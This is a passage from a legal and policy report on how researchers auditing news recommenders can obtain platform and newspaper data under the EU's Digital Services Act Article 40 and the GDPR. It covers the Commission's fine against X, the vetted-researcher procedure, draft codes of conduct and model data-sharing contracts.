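| Typical data | Public posts | Impression logs, ranking data, results of internal tests |
| Who qualifies | Researchers with or without an institution | Vetted researchers at research organisations |
| Who handles the application | The platform | The Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the platform has its EU base |
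| Speed | Without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible | A decision within 80 working days, which the coordinator can extend |
| Must researchers publish their results free of charge? | No | Yes |
| Available since | 2023 | October 2025 |

Researchers on both routes must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and request only the data the project needs. An auditor who wants public posts and impression logs from the same platform has to use both routes. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, gives a content library and an interface for public posts as examples of what a platform might offer on the first route.

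The research must also concern systemic risks in the EU. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, civic discourse, public health or fundamental rights. The DSA counts the freedom and pluralism of the media among those rights, which helps news auditors. A study of whether a video feed demotes local news outlets before an election should qualify, but one on whether readers enjoy its recommendations probably would not.

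### The decision against X

On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA. Of this, €40 million was for X's treatment of researchers seeking public data, and the rest was for its verification badges and its archive of advertisements.

Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee, who call the DSA censorship, made the details public early by posting a partly redacted copy of the Commission's decision in January 2026. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) examines the sections on researchers. Neither Marsh nor Seiling is neutral. Oliver Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that tried and failed to get data from X, and LK Seiling coordinates a project that tracks researchers' applications. But their account of X's conduct comes from the decision, which drew on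 X's internal documents and on exchanges with more than 20 researchers and experts.

For the first five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7%. X told the Commission that three employees assessed applications part-time. X repeatedly took more than a month to reply to applicants but gave them two weeks to answer its questions. It often asked about one point and then rejected the application on another. It steered rejected applicants towards its paid interface. The access it offered approved researchers was equivalent to a commercial package that anyone could buy for $5,000 or more a month.

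X defended some of its rejections with a narrow reading of Article 40(12), and the Commission disagreed with most of it:

- **Cost.** Charging researchers, particularly when there is no free alternative, unlawfully restricts their access.
- **Affiliation.** A platform cannot turn someone away just because they have no institution. Only the route to non-public data requires one.
- **Location.** Researchers outside the EU qualify if their work helps people understand risks in the EU. If the data leaves the EU, X is responsible for making the transfer comply with the GDPR.
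- **Subject.** X wanted research to be directly and exclusively about risks in the EU, and about its own systems rather than how people used them. The Commission accepted studies of users and content, and studies that look at other countries to understand a European risk better.
- **Scraping.** X's terms of service prohibited researchers from collecting public data themselves. The Commission found this "in direct contradiction with" Article 40(12).

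The one complaint it did not uphold was about how long X let researchers keep their access.

The scraping finding matters most to auditors because it protects a source of data that the platform does not control. The Commission told X to stop using its contracts to prevent qualified researchers from scraping public data. It also decided that researchers do not need X's permission first, since waiting for it could be an undue delay.

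X has not finished carrying out the decision. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that on July 16 the Commission approved X's promises to provide free access, screen applications faster and rewrite its terms on scraping. A month earlier the European Board for Digital Services, on which the national coordinators sit, had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. X has until mid-January 2027 to make the changes, and an outside auditor will then assess them.

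X's companies, their parent X.AI Holdings and Elon Musk are also challenging the decision in three separate cases brought on February 16, 2026, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. The EU General Court's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) lists eight arguments from X.AI Holdings, including that the Commission read Article 40(12) too broadly and imposed obligations on X that the article does not contain. If the court agrees with that argument, researchers could lose the protection for scraping. The court could also annul the decision against X.AI Holdings on other grounds, such as the Commission having addressed it to the wrong company, without ruling on what researchers may do. The lawsuits do not by themselves suspend the decision.

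### The cases against Meta and TikTok

In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were also failing to give researchers adequate access to public data. A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's objections and gives the company a chance to respond, but does not order any changes.

Both companies have since settled other parts of their cases. TikTok made binding commitments on advertising in December 2025, but the investigation into its handling of researchers' access continued, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. Meta made its first binding commitments under the DSA on November 30, 2026. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes promises about reporting illegal posts and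 handling users' complaints, but does not mention researchers. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) said that platforms had not offered strong enough commitments in the other investigations.

X had rejected about three quarters of researchers' applications for data and TikTok had approved about three quarters, according to figures that LK Seiling and Sophia Graf presented at a conference in March 2026 (Bruns, 2026, *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms*). The figures are rough because they come from a tracker that covers only researchers who chose to report the results of their own applications. TikTok's high approval rate is compatible with the Commission's case against it, because an approved researcher may still receive incomplete data. Bekavac and Mayer found incomplete data when they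 compared official interfaces with real feeds.

### How far Article 40(12) works as a safe harbour

Article 40(12) protects researchers indirectly. It has no clause barring lawsuits against them, but a platform that enforces a scraping ban against a qualified researcher breaches its duty to give access and risks a fine.

The platform-law scholar Daphne Keller defends this reading in Verfassungsblog's *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (2025). She thinks it would be absurd to let a platform cancel a legal duty by rewriting its terms of service. The Commission had raised the same objection to the terms of the shopping platforms AliExpress and Temu, so its position is not based only on X's behaviour. Keller also cites the legal scholar Martin Husovec, who argues that Article 40(12) must give researchers immunity for some uses of data that the law did not previously permit.

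But the extent of that immunity is uncertain. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the case law has not settled whether individuals can enforce the DSA in court. A European academic sued over scraping could cite the X decision, but a national court might have to decide for itself how a duty that the Commission enforces affects a private contract. An American court would have even less reason to follow the Commission, so a US academic could qualify for access under EU law and still face a contract claim at home over the same scraping.

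Auditors of recommenders also face uncertainty about what counts as "publicly accessible". The posts in a feed may be public, but their order is unique to one account. An auditor measuring how high a feed places news needs that order, and usually needs a test account to see it. The platform could argue that a personalised feed is not public. The auditor could reply that the posts in it are public and that anyone can open an account. Keller argues that a platform should not be able to exclude posts from research by putting them behind a login it grants automatically to everyone, if users meant those posts to be public. Her argument supports access to the posts but does not settle whether their ranking is public.

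Test accounts may also break rules unrelated to scraping. The order to X concerns contractual bans on collecting public data and arguably does not cover bans on false names. A researcher who scrapes public posts under her own name has a much stronger legal position than one who runs 40 test accounts under invented names.

Some posts are also hard to classify as public or private. Facebook has "private" groups with millions of members, while many technically public posts were meant for a handful of relatives. Keller would usually treat such posts as eligible for research but require each project to justify what it collects and protect the people involved. She would also let researchers keep posts that a platform later removes. An audit team that had to delete these posts could no longer show what the feed had promoted. When users delete their own posts, she thinks the research plan should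 consider their interest in having them gone.

The decision against X also gives researchers some protection from technical barriers. X can still block a scraper it does not recognise, but if the researcher contacts X and shows that she qualifies, X should let her continue, for example by exempting her IP address. US proposals that only bar lawsuits would leave the block in place. Even with the EU's protection, a few weeks of argument with a platform could ruin a study of an election campaign.

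Article 40(12) also helps researchers meet the lawful-access condition in the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining for research. Keller points out that the two laws complement each other, because the exception permits the copying and the DSA obliges the platform to give access. Data protection law still applies in full, so users can still bring claims against a researcher who handles their posts carelessly.

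Marsh and Seiling identify two other gaps. Researchers may use the data only for work that contributes to understanding systemic risks, but it is unclear whether that restricts what they can later do with their results. It is also unclear how they should challenge an unfounded refusal. They can complain to a coordinator or to the Commission, but the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency warns that the Commission looks for signs of a systemic breach and will not give an opinion on individual cases.

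### How to request non-public data

The procedure for non-public data is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, which took effect on October 29, 2025. A request goes through the following steps:

1. **Application.** The lead researcher applies through an online portal. The application must show that every member of the team belongs to a research organisation, as EU copyright law defines one, and is independent of commercial interests relevant to the project. It must also disclose the funding, describe the data, explain why the project needs them, and set out the risks and safeguards. The team must promise to publish its results free of charge.
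2. **Vetting.** Researchers can apply to the coordinator in their own country or the one where the platform has its EU base. The second always makes the decision, within 80 working days unless it gives reasons for needing longer. It can consult data protection authorities and independent experts.
3. **Reasoned request.** If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal request that fixes the conditions of access and the dates on which access starts and ends. It also publishes an overview on the portal.
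4. **Amendment.** The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it does not have the data, or if providing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative. The coordinator decides within another 15 days.
5. **Mediation.** A platform that disagrees with the decision has five working days to ask for mediation, at its own expense. The coordinator can decline. If it takes part, the two sides have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and begin, and the mediation can last up to 40 more. If they do not agree, the coordinator's decision stands.
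6. **Access.** The platform either sends the data to the researchers or lets them work on the data in a secure environment. It must supply whatever documentation they need to understand the data.
7. **Publication.** The researchers publish their results, while protecting any personal or confidential data.

Recital 13 of the delegated act lists data that researchers can request, including records of the content that individual users saw and how they engaged with it, the data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, in which a platform shows different versions of a feature to different users. The first of these is effectively an impression log. A/B tests could be even more valuable, because they can show how changing only the ranking affected people's news diet.

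Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but researchers can also request data that a catalogue leaves out. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, described the catalogues as underdeveloped and superficial in a keynote on September 16, 2026.

If the data are available elsewhere, the researchers must explain why that source is not good enough. The delegated act is clearer than PATA about what counts as a good explanation, and lets them cite evidence that the other source is poor or unreliable. A team could cite posts missing from a platform's research interface as a reason to ask for the internal data.

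Trade secrets will probably cause the most disputes, since the weights in a ranking formula are an obvious example. Under recital 21, a platform's commercial interests do not automatically justify refusal, but they can justify stricter conditions. The coordinator has to consider how likely and how serious the harm would be, and how far the conditions reduce it. A platform that fears leaks may therefore have to let researchers examine its ranking data in a secure environment where they cannot copy it.

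The platform may itself run the environment in which researchers access its data. The operator must log each researcher's access, so a platform that runs the environment could learn a good deal about an audit's direction before the results are published. An environment run by a third party, which the delegated act also allows, would better protect the auditor's independence.

Once access begins, the platform cannot add its own rules on how researchers process personal data. It also cannot limit the standard software they use or make them delete data early, unless the coordinator included this in the request. The delegated act does not ban confidentiality agreements, but the coordinator sets the conditions. The act has no equivalent of PATA's FTC check before researchers publish.

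The procedure can take nearly eight months, or longer if the coordinator extends its own deadline. If every stage takes the maximum time, 145 working days and a further 30 calendar days pass between the application and the end of mediation. The delay matters less for logs than for front pages, because a researcher can request last year's records after an election is over. But a platform can seek an amendment to the request because it no longer has the data, and the delegated act does not require platforms to preserve data while an application is pending.

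### Whether the duty protects the firm

A platform that receives a reasoned request is in a much safer legal position than a newspaper that volunteers its log. The GDPR allows a company to process personal data when a legal obligation requires it, and Recital 30 of the delegated act confirms that Article 40(4) creates such an obligation. The recital adds that the delegated act meets the GDPR's condition for processing sensitive data, such as political opinions, on grounds of substantial public interest. If a Facebook user objects that Meta gave her viewing history to a university, Meta can answer that the law required it.

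This defence covers only the processing needed to provide the requested data. Meta could still be liable if it sent additional data or used an insecure channel. The point about sensitive data carries less weight because it appears only in a recital, which guides the interpretation of EU law but lacks the force of an article. The user can still sue or complain to a regulator, whereas PATA would stop a claim based solely on the release. The delegated act also gives the platform no express defence against a claim by a photographer or news agency whose work is in the data, although the platform could again argue that it was obeying the law.

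Even with a coordinator's approval, the university needs its own legal basis under the GDPR and is responsible for what it does with the data. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise that universities applying together agree in advance on how they would share liability after a security incident.

Article 40 does not shield platforms from liability for what researchers find. Under Recital 2 of the delegated act, vetted researchers' findings are expected to help enforce the DSA, and the Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Few platforms would join a voluntary scheme on those terms, but Article 40 makes sharing compulsory, and fear of what an audit might find is not a ground for amending a request. Of the designs now in force, this comes closest to protecting a platform for sharing data while leaving it answerable for misconduct. However, the protection covers only compelled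 sharing, so a platform that shares data without a request from a coordinator cannot claim it.

### The first applications

Coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, almost seven months after the portal opened. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that most were for data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features.

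One rejected team, made up of two computer scientists and a lawyer from two Dutch universities, published its experience. The team, which included Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi, wanted to study paid political influencers and live streams on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. It asked for public posts that TikTok's research interface did not reliably provide, and for non-public data such as the posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines.

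The team applied to the Dutch coordinator on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish coordinator rejected the application on February 19, 2026, on five of its seven criteria. It found that the applicants had not:

- proved that they qualified as vetted researchers
- said enough about their independence from commercial interests
- shown that they could meet the requirements for security and confidentiality
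- justified the data and the time periods they had asked for
- explained what they would publish and how they would protect personal data when doing so.

Some of this was due to paperwork. All three worked full-time at universities, but the documents they sent to prove it were not in an official language of the Irish authority. They had expected Dutch law to govern an application made in the Netherlands, but the Dutch coordinator's assessment was only an opinion, and Irish law governed the decision. They had also applied before the coordinators published much of their guidance.

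The coordinator also had more substantial criticisms. It wanted more than the kind of security plan that had won the team research grants. Two members of the team had even taken part in a European Research Council pilot on how Article 40 should work. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure run by the whole university, with its lawyers, security staff and data protection officer involved from the start. They do not think the standard is necessarily wrong, given how sensitive the data are, but it favours large universities that can spare those people.

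Coordinators had not approved any applications by the time of Weller's keynote in mid-September 2026, nearly eleven months after the portal opened. Bruns reports that Weller explained the delay by saying coordinators review each application closely and go through several rounds of questions before they consider approving it. The Irish coordinator handles most of the work because most of the platforms have their EU base in Ireland. A team that wants to compare platforms must apply separately for each one.

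It is too soon to call the route a failure, because first applications under a new law are often poor and each published decision should make the next application easier to write. Nobody has yet tested whether a platform hands over a usable impression log, or whether its GDPR defence succeeds when a user complains, and these are the parts that matter most to this question.

### The gap for news

Article 40 is most useful for studying how a social platform treats the news. A university could ask TikTok for a sample of European users' viewing histories from the month before an election, limited to videos from news outlets, along with the data TikTok used to rank those videos. The university could then measure whether people of different ages or interests received different coverage.

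The same university has no such right against a newspaper. Few newspapers reach the threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU, and even one that did would probably fall outside the DSA's definition of an online platform. The definition covers services that store information at their users' request and make it available to the public, whereas a newspaper publishes its own journalism. Its comment section does not change this, because the DSA excludes minor features of another service and gives a newspaper's comments as an example.

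The right to platform data may not cover news aggregators. Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms* named 19 companies with designated services in July 2025, including Google and Microsoft, which run the aggregators Google News and MSN. But the Commission designates individual services, so a company's other products are not automatically covered. Its first list, in April 2023, included Google Search, YouTube, Google Maps, Google Play and Google Shopping, as well as Microsoft's Bing and LinkedIn, but not Google News or MSN. An aggregator that gathers articles itself might also argue that it is not an online platform because it does not store them at anyone's request. An auditor would have a stronger claim to data about the news results in Google Search, which is a designated service.

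In its latest designations, in August 2026, the Commission named Reddit and the gaming service Roblox as very large online platforms and ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Bruns notes that the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web and the DSA has no separate category for AI services. ChatGPT acts as a news recommender when it selects which outlets to use in answering a question about the day's news. Designated services have four months to comply, so researchers should be able to request ChatGPT's data from about the end of 2026. They could ask which outlets it cited to different users, and how often.

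Designations can also end. Peers reports that the Commission withdrew the designation of the pornography site Stripchat, and that Amazon and Zalando are appealing against theirs after losing in the General Court. Researchers running a long audit could lose their right to new data if the platform's audience shrank.

Supporters of compulsory access could ask the EU to extend Article 40 to news services. Lowering the threshold would not be enough, for two reasons. A newspaper's choice of what to recommend is partly an editorial decision, so letting a regulator order access to the records behind it would raise concerns about press freedom. The right of access is also defined in terms of systemic risks, which newspapers have no duty to assess.

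In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations that require online services to provide information for independent research into online safety. Researchers gain rights only if ministers make such regulations. Ministers could design a simpler procedure than the EU's and need not limit it to services with tens of millions of users. But the power applies to services covered by the UK's Online Safety Act, which is mainly about search engines and sites where users share content with each other. That Act exempts sites where users can only comment on what the publisher has posted, so most newspapers would not be covered in the UK either.

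## Voluntary sharing under a data protection code of conduct

An academic who wants a newspaper's impression log has to ask for it, because the EU's right to platform data does not cover newspapers' own websites. A newspaper that would like to help may still refuse, because handing over the log could breach the GDPR. A code of conduct could set out how to share the data lawfully, but it would not stop a reader from suing, and there is no sign that regulators have approved one for this purpose.

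### The Dagstuhl proposal

In November 2019, 22 academics in computing, law and the social sciences met for a week in Germany to discuss diversity in news recommendations, as recorded in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Diversity, Fairness, and Data-Driven Personalization in (News) Recommender System*. They wanted to know how recommenders affect the range of views people encounter, and thought much of this research required industry data. Their manifesto therefore called for "a safe harbor for academic research with industry data".

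The safe harbour that Bernstein and colleagues proposed is a code of conduct that researchers and platforms would draft together under Article 40 of the GDPR, rather than an immunity from lawsuits like the one US copyright law gives online hosts. Article 40 of the GDPR lets organisations write detailed rules for complying with data protection law. It does not force anyone to share data, unlike Article 40 of the DSA, which compels very large platforms to do so.

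The manifesto gives the example of a study of whether news services show people a diverse set of political positions. News organisations would have to supply:

- a set of articles
- any existing metadata, such as the political viewpoints in each article, with an explanation of how someone labelled them
- data on how a representative sample of users opened, clicked and commented on the articles
- data on exactly how the recommender presented the news to users, and in what context.

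The data would have to cover a long enough period that one extraordinary event did not distort the results, and several organisations would have to provide data for the same period.

The last two items on the list together come close to an impression log. Some publishers lack the data for the fourth. The news app that Park audited, for example, did not record whether a recommended item had appeared on the screen. The list leaves out the ranking model and its weights, so a publisher could provide everything on it without revealing the trade secrets it probably guards most closely.

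### Who is responsible for the data

The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded body that brings together fact-checkers and researchers, details how this applies to research in a draft code of conduct, which is part of its *Report of the European Digital Media Observatory’s Working Group* (2022). Under the draft, the firm is usually the controller when it prepares the data and makes them available, and the university is usually the controller for the research.

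A newspaper and the researchers it shares data with become joint controllers if they decide the purposes and methods of the research together. The newspaper can insist on strict security without becoming a joint controller, but it risks becoming one if it helps choose the research questions.

A newspaper could owe more compensation as a joint controller than if it had only supplied the data. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, each controller involved in the same processing can be made to pay a reader's full compensation, unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the harm. Suppose a court awards 1,000 readers €300 each after a leak that was mostly the university's fault. If the newspaper was a joint controller, the readers could collect the full €300,000 from it, and it would then have to recover the university's share. If it had only supplied the data, and had done so securely,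 it would have a much better chance of paying nothing.

### The legal conditions for sharing

The university needs a legal basis for its research, usually either a public-interest task laid down in law or "legitimate interests". A researcher who relies on legitimate interests must have a legitimate purpose that requires the personal data, and must show that readers' interests do not outweigh the research. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks, so some public universities will need to find a suitable national law.

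The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, is generally sympathetic to research. Its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*, issued for consultation in April 2026, would often let researchers give their work significant weight when balancing it against readers' interests.

The newspaper needs a legal basis too. The GDPR presumes that reusing data for research is compatible with the purpose for which a firm first collected them. EDMO's draft concluded that a firm with a valid basis for its original use needs no new one to share the data. The EDPB is more cautious and would require the newspaper to check that its original basis also suits the research. Legitimate interests often will, but consent may not, because a reader who agreed to personalised recommendations has not necessarily agreed to let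 a university study her data. The newspaper might then have to ask for her consent again or rely on a different basis.

A log that reveals political opinions needs an additional exemption under Article 9 of the GDPR, which the presumption of compatibility does not provide. The research exemption applies only where EU or national law has put it into effect. The EDPB lists laws meant to do this in countries including Denmark, France, Germany and Italy, but has not reviewed them. Without such a law, the parties would generally need readers' explicit consent. Readers who agreed might differ from those who refused, which would undermine the representative sample requested in the manifesto.

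This is probably the hardest condition for a newspaper to meet. When a regulator orders a very large platform to share data, the platform can cite the DSA's rules as grounds for processing sensitive data. A newspaper that shares its log voluntarily cannot rely on those rules, and its own country's law may be less helpful than a neighbouring country's.

A newspaper that decides to reuse its log for research must also tell readers beforehand, and the EDPB wants this done early enough for them to consider the effects and exercise their rights. The newspaper can easily email subscribers, but it may have no way to contact visitors who never registered. If finding their contact details would take disproportionate effort, the EDPB's draft would accept indirect notice, and a prominent announcement on the newspaper's website might be enough. The university, which did not collect the data from readers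 itself, may be exempt on similar grounds from notifying each of them.

Article 89 of the GDPR requires safeguards. Researchers should use anonymous data if they are adequate for the project. Otherwise they should normally use pseudonymous data, in which codes replace names and the key is kept separately. Ethical review, secure computers and confidentiality agreements can add further protection.

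Anonymous data will seldom be enough for a study of personalisation, which needs long reading histories. EDMO's working group considered differential privacy but decided not to recommend it. The technique adds random noise to results to make individuals hard to identify. It limits how many analyses researchers can run, and the noise changes each time, so nobody can reproduce a result exactly. Smaller datasets need more noise, which would be a particular problem for a local newspaper.

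### When an audit counts as research

These relaxed rules apply only to scientific research, for which the EDPB proposes six tests. The work should be methodical, ethical, verifiable and independent, aim to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing, and have the potential to contribute something new. A project that passes all six can be presumed to be research. It may still qualify if it fails a test, though the controller then has to justify calling it research. A retailer's study of its own customers for marketing does not qualify, and a newspaper's routine analysis of clicks would probably fail for the same reasons.

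Under the EDPB's test of independence, researchers must be free to choose their questions and methods and to publish their results. A newspaper that demanded a veto over publication would therefore weaken its legal case for sharing the log. Such a veto would not prevent the university from relying on the text and data mining exception under EU copyright law.

### How regulators approve a code

The GDPR sets out the procedure for a code of conduct:

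1. A body that represents a category of controllers drafts the code. It should consult the people affected, including readers where feasible.
2. It submits the draft to a national data protection authority, which approves the code if it contains sufficient safeguards.
3. If the code covers activities in several EU countries, the EDPB gives an opinion before the authority decides. The European Commission can later declare an approved code valid throughout the EU.
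4. A monitoring body, which the authority must accredit, checks that signatories follow the code. It can suspend or exclude those that do not.

Building this system has taken years. The EDPB's documents on codes of conduct show that it was still giving opinions on Bulgaria's and Slovenia's requirements for monitoring bodies in July 2022, four years after the GDPR took effect. The rules on monitoring bodies do not apply to public authorities, which may include some public universities.

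A newspaper that signs an approved code can use its adherence as evidence that it complies with the GDPR. Regulators must also take that adherence into account when they decide whether to fine the newspaper and how much. The code can also help with data transfers outside the EU, for example to an American university, if the recipient makes binding commitments to apply the code's safeguards.

### Is a code a safe harbour?

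A code of conduct does not bar any claims, so it is not a safe harbour in the ordinary legal sense. A regulator can still investigate a newspaper that follows the code, and a reader can still sue it. A court might also decide that the code is based on a misreading of the GDPR. By contrast, PATA, the US bill, would bar claims that arise solely from the release of data to approved researchers.

Bernstein and colleagues also hoped that a code would give data sharing "a solid legal basis". A code could explain which legal basis to use, but it could not create one, or supply a research exemption for data about political opinions if national law has none. It also would not deal with a news agency's copyright or with wrongdoing that an audit reveals.

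There is still a good case for what the manifesto proposed, whatever it is called. Company lawyers often refuse data requests because they are unsure what the law allows, and platforms have repeatedly told researchers that the GDPR is unclear. A regulator that had approved a code would find it awkward to fine a newspaper for following it carefully. A code would also make it harder for publishers to use privacy as an excuse, and any that still refused would have to explain their other concerns.

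Following the code would protect the newspaper better against regulators than against readers, because readers' claims go to courts that had no part in approving the code. The researcher would gain a clearer way to receive data, but no protection for scraping or using test accounts.

### The Observatory's draft code

EDMO took up the idea in November 2020, when it asked whether it should lead work on a code. The next year it set up a working group of 12 members, including Claes de Vreese, an organiser of the Dagstuhl workshop. The members came from universities, a research institute, a campaign group, a think tank, Google, Meta and Twitter, but none came from a news publisher. The draft code still lets researchers request data from any controller, so a newspaper could use most of the code.

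Under the draft, the firm first publishes a codebook that describes its data and rates their risk. A researcher then writes a proposal, chooses safeguards to match the risk, and gets approval from ethical and methodological reviewers. The firm checks that the project qualifies, and the two sides sign a contract. The researcher's organisation must have non-profit research as one of its main aims, and can use the data only for the proposed project.

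The firm's check is the weak point, because a company could reject an audit it disliked by finding fault with the proposal. The working group recognised this and recommended that an independent body review both the researchers' proposals and the firms' codebooks. Meta supported the idea in a letter published with the report, arguing that firms had to guard against misuse of their data but that their reviews could conflict with researchers' independence. Twitter agreed that such a body was critical, but thought the rules on sensitive data were still too uncertain and worried that the draft would give access to organisations whose real aim was advocacy.

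EDMO (2022) announced that further consultation and approval by data protection authorities would follow "in the coming weeks". That timeline was optimistic, since the working group's own report said that the code had no monitoring body and no owner to take responsibility for it. An owner would have to represent both companies and researchers, and no existing organisation did. EDMO's web page *Access To Platform Data For Researchers* still describes the code as a draft awaiting further consultation.

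EDMO's later work moved towards compulsory access. While regulators were preparing the DSA's procedure for vetted researchers, EDMO ran a data-sharing pilot designed partly to inform them (EDMO, 2024). This shift made sense for large platforms, but it left newspapers with neither a duty to share data nor an approved code for sharing it voluntarily.

A code for newspapers might be easier to set up in one country than across the EU. A national press association and a group of universities could create a joint body to own it. They would need approval from only one authority and could fit the code to one country's law on sensitive data. But they would have to pay for a monitoring body, and publishers might not think this worthwhile for a few research projects a year.

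### The September 2026 guidelines and the GDPR reform

The EDPB adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) on September 17, 2026. The guidelines discuss how codes of conduct under the two laws relate to each other, and say that data protection authorities should be involved, where appropriate, in developing codes under the DSA. They have no section on researchers' access to data, so they do not settle how a firm should share its logs.

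The guidelines do give auditors clearer standards for judging platforms. A platform that offers a feed without profiling must present that option fairly and not nudge users away from it. While a user has it switched on, the platform should not keep collecting data to profile her. The EDPB also thinks that showing someone particular content could, in serious cases, count as an automated "decision" under the GDPR, which would bring stricter rules. If an audit found a platform still profiling people who had opted out, the platform could face enforcement, and a code on data sharing would not protect it.

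The GDPR's research rules may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. According to *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, it would define scientific research in the GDPR for the first time and confirm that reusing personal data for research is automatically compatible with the purpose it was collected for. In a joint opinion, data protection authorities welcomed the research changes but wanted a clearer definition, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

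Member states were less enthusiastic. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February 20 draft for their negotiators, removed the new definition, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal because it saw the definition as an attempt to expand what counts as research. In May, negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI part of the package, but Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported in June that the two parts had "diverged sharply".

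This makes the EDPB's six tests more important, since they may be the most detailed definition available for some time. Privacy Next's *Response to public consultation on draft guidelines 01 2026* objects that the board should not build such a framework while legislators are still deciding whether to write their own. The objection is fair, but newspapers and universities need a definition in the meantime. They would be wise to design projects that pass all six tests, since those projects would probably satisfy any definition legislators adopt.

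### What a contract can add

A newspaper and a university can sign a contract without waiting for a code. They could adapt EDMO's model *Data Sharing Agreement* (2022), which was written to accompany the draft code and still has a blank space for the code's title.

The model lets the firm keep sensitive data in a secure room on its own premises. The firm can ban phones and cameras there and ask for background checks, and researchers cannot copy or remove data without permission. This reduces the risk of a leak but also lets the firm see who comes in and when.

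The newspaper could also keep the log and have its staff run the analysis on the university's instructions. The EDPB gives a similar example, in which a company analyses loyalty-card data for a business school that never receives the data. The school is the controller of the research, and the company works on its behalf. Leaving the log with the newspaper is good for privacy but awkward for an audit, because the newspaper would be testing its own recommender. EDMO's working group rejected a related system, in which researchers submit code and get back only results, because they could not explore the data or fix errors in their code properly.

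Some terms in the model agreement could hinder auditors. For example, the firm can suspend access if a researcher's use of the data "may subject Discloser or any third party to any liability". The clause appears among security provisions and was probably meant for leaks and misuse. But read literally, it would let a newspaper suspend access for a team that was about to find evidence of unlawful profiling. A safer version would cover only liability for sharing the data and expressly exclude liability for what the research finds.

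The model also needs clearer terms on publication, since none of its 22 clauses is devoted to it. Researchers can disclose confidential information where this is necessary for the project, but the parties could disagree about what that allows a paper to include. Researchers can also give confidential information to a regulator if the law requires them to, but the clause does not clearly allow them to volunteer it. Either side can ask a court to block a breach of confidentiality without proving any loss, and even a short delay in publication could make an election study much less useful.

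An auditor should ask for an express right to publish without the newspaper's approval. The newspaper could have a few weeks to point out personal data or trade secrets, and an independent person could settle disagreements.

The model also lets the firm decide whether researchers return or delete the data when the agreement ends. The EDPB accepts that researchers will typically need to keep data long enough for others to check the results. The parties could put a copy in a secure archive for an agreed period, which would also help if the newspaper later disputed the findings.

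Contracts can also divide the cost of a lawsuit. Under EDMO's model, a party that has to compensate a reader can recover the share for which another party was responsible. A newspaper could ask for a stronger indemnity covering all its losses from the project. This would protect the newspaper only up to the amount the university could pay, and national law may not let the newspaper pass on a regulator's fine. Few universities would accept unlimited liability for one research project, so the parties would probably have to agree on a cap or buy insurance.

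None of these terms binds the reader. If her data leak, she can sue whichever party is liable under the GDPR, regardless of how the parties agreed to divide the compensation between them. She can also complain to a regulator, which can order both parties to stop. The model's licence to use the intellectual property in the data also cannot cover a news agency's articles without the agency's permission.

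A contract does even less to protect the newspaper from liability for what the researchers find. The university could promise not to sue, but it would seldom have grounds to sue anyway. The claims would belong to readers whom the newspaper had profiled unlawfully, and the contract would not bind them because they had not signed it.

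## The case against broader access and immunity

Critics of wider access object on grounds of privacy, trade secrets, editorial freedom, political misuse and "capture", meaning a firm's influence over the people who audit it. Privacy is the best reason to limit researchers' immunity, and editorial freedom is the best reason not to force newspapers to share their data. Trade secrets justify strict conditions on access but seldom a refusal. The political objection is mostly about what regulators do with research. The risk of capture is a reason to compel firms to give researchers access.

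### Privacy and the Cambridge Analytica data

Anyone with a log of a reader's clicks can guess at her health, religion and politics if she has read about chemotherapy, a church synod and one party's leadership contest. It may not take many clicks. *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018), a report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), cites a claim by academics at Cambridge University's Psychometrics Centre that as few as 68 Facebook "likes" could predict traits such as political affiliation with high accuracy. The report is also the fullest official account of how an academic supplied Facebook data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

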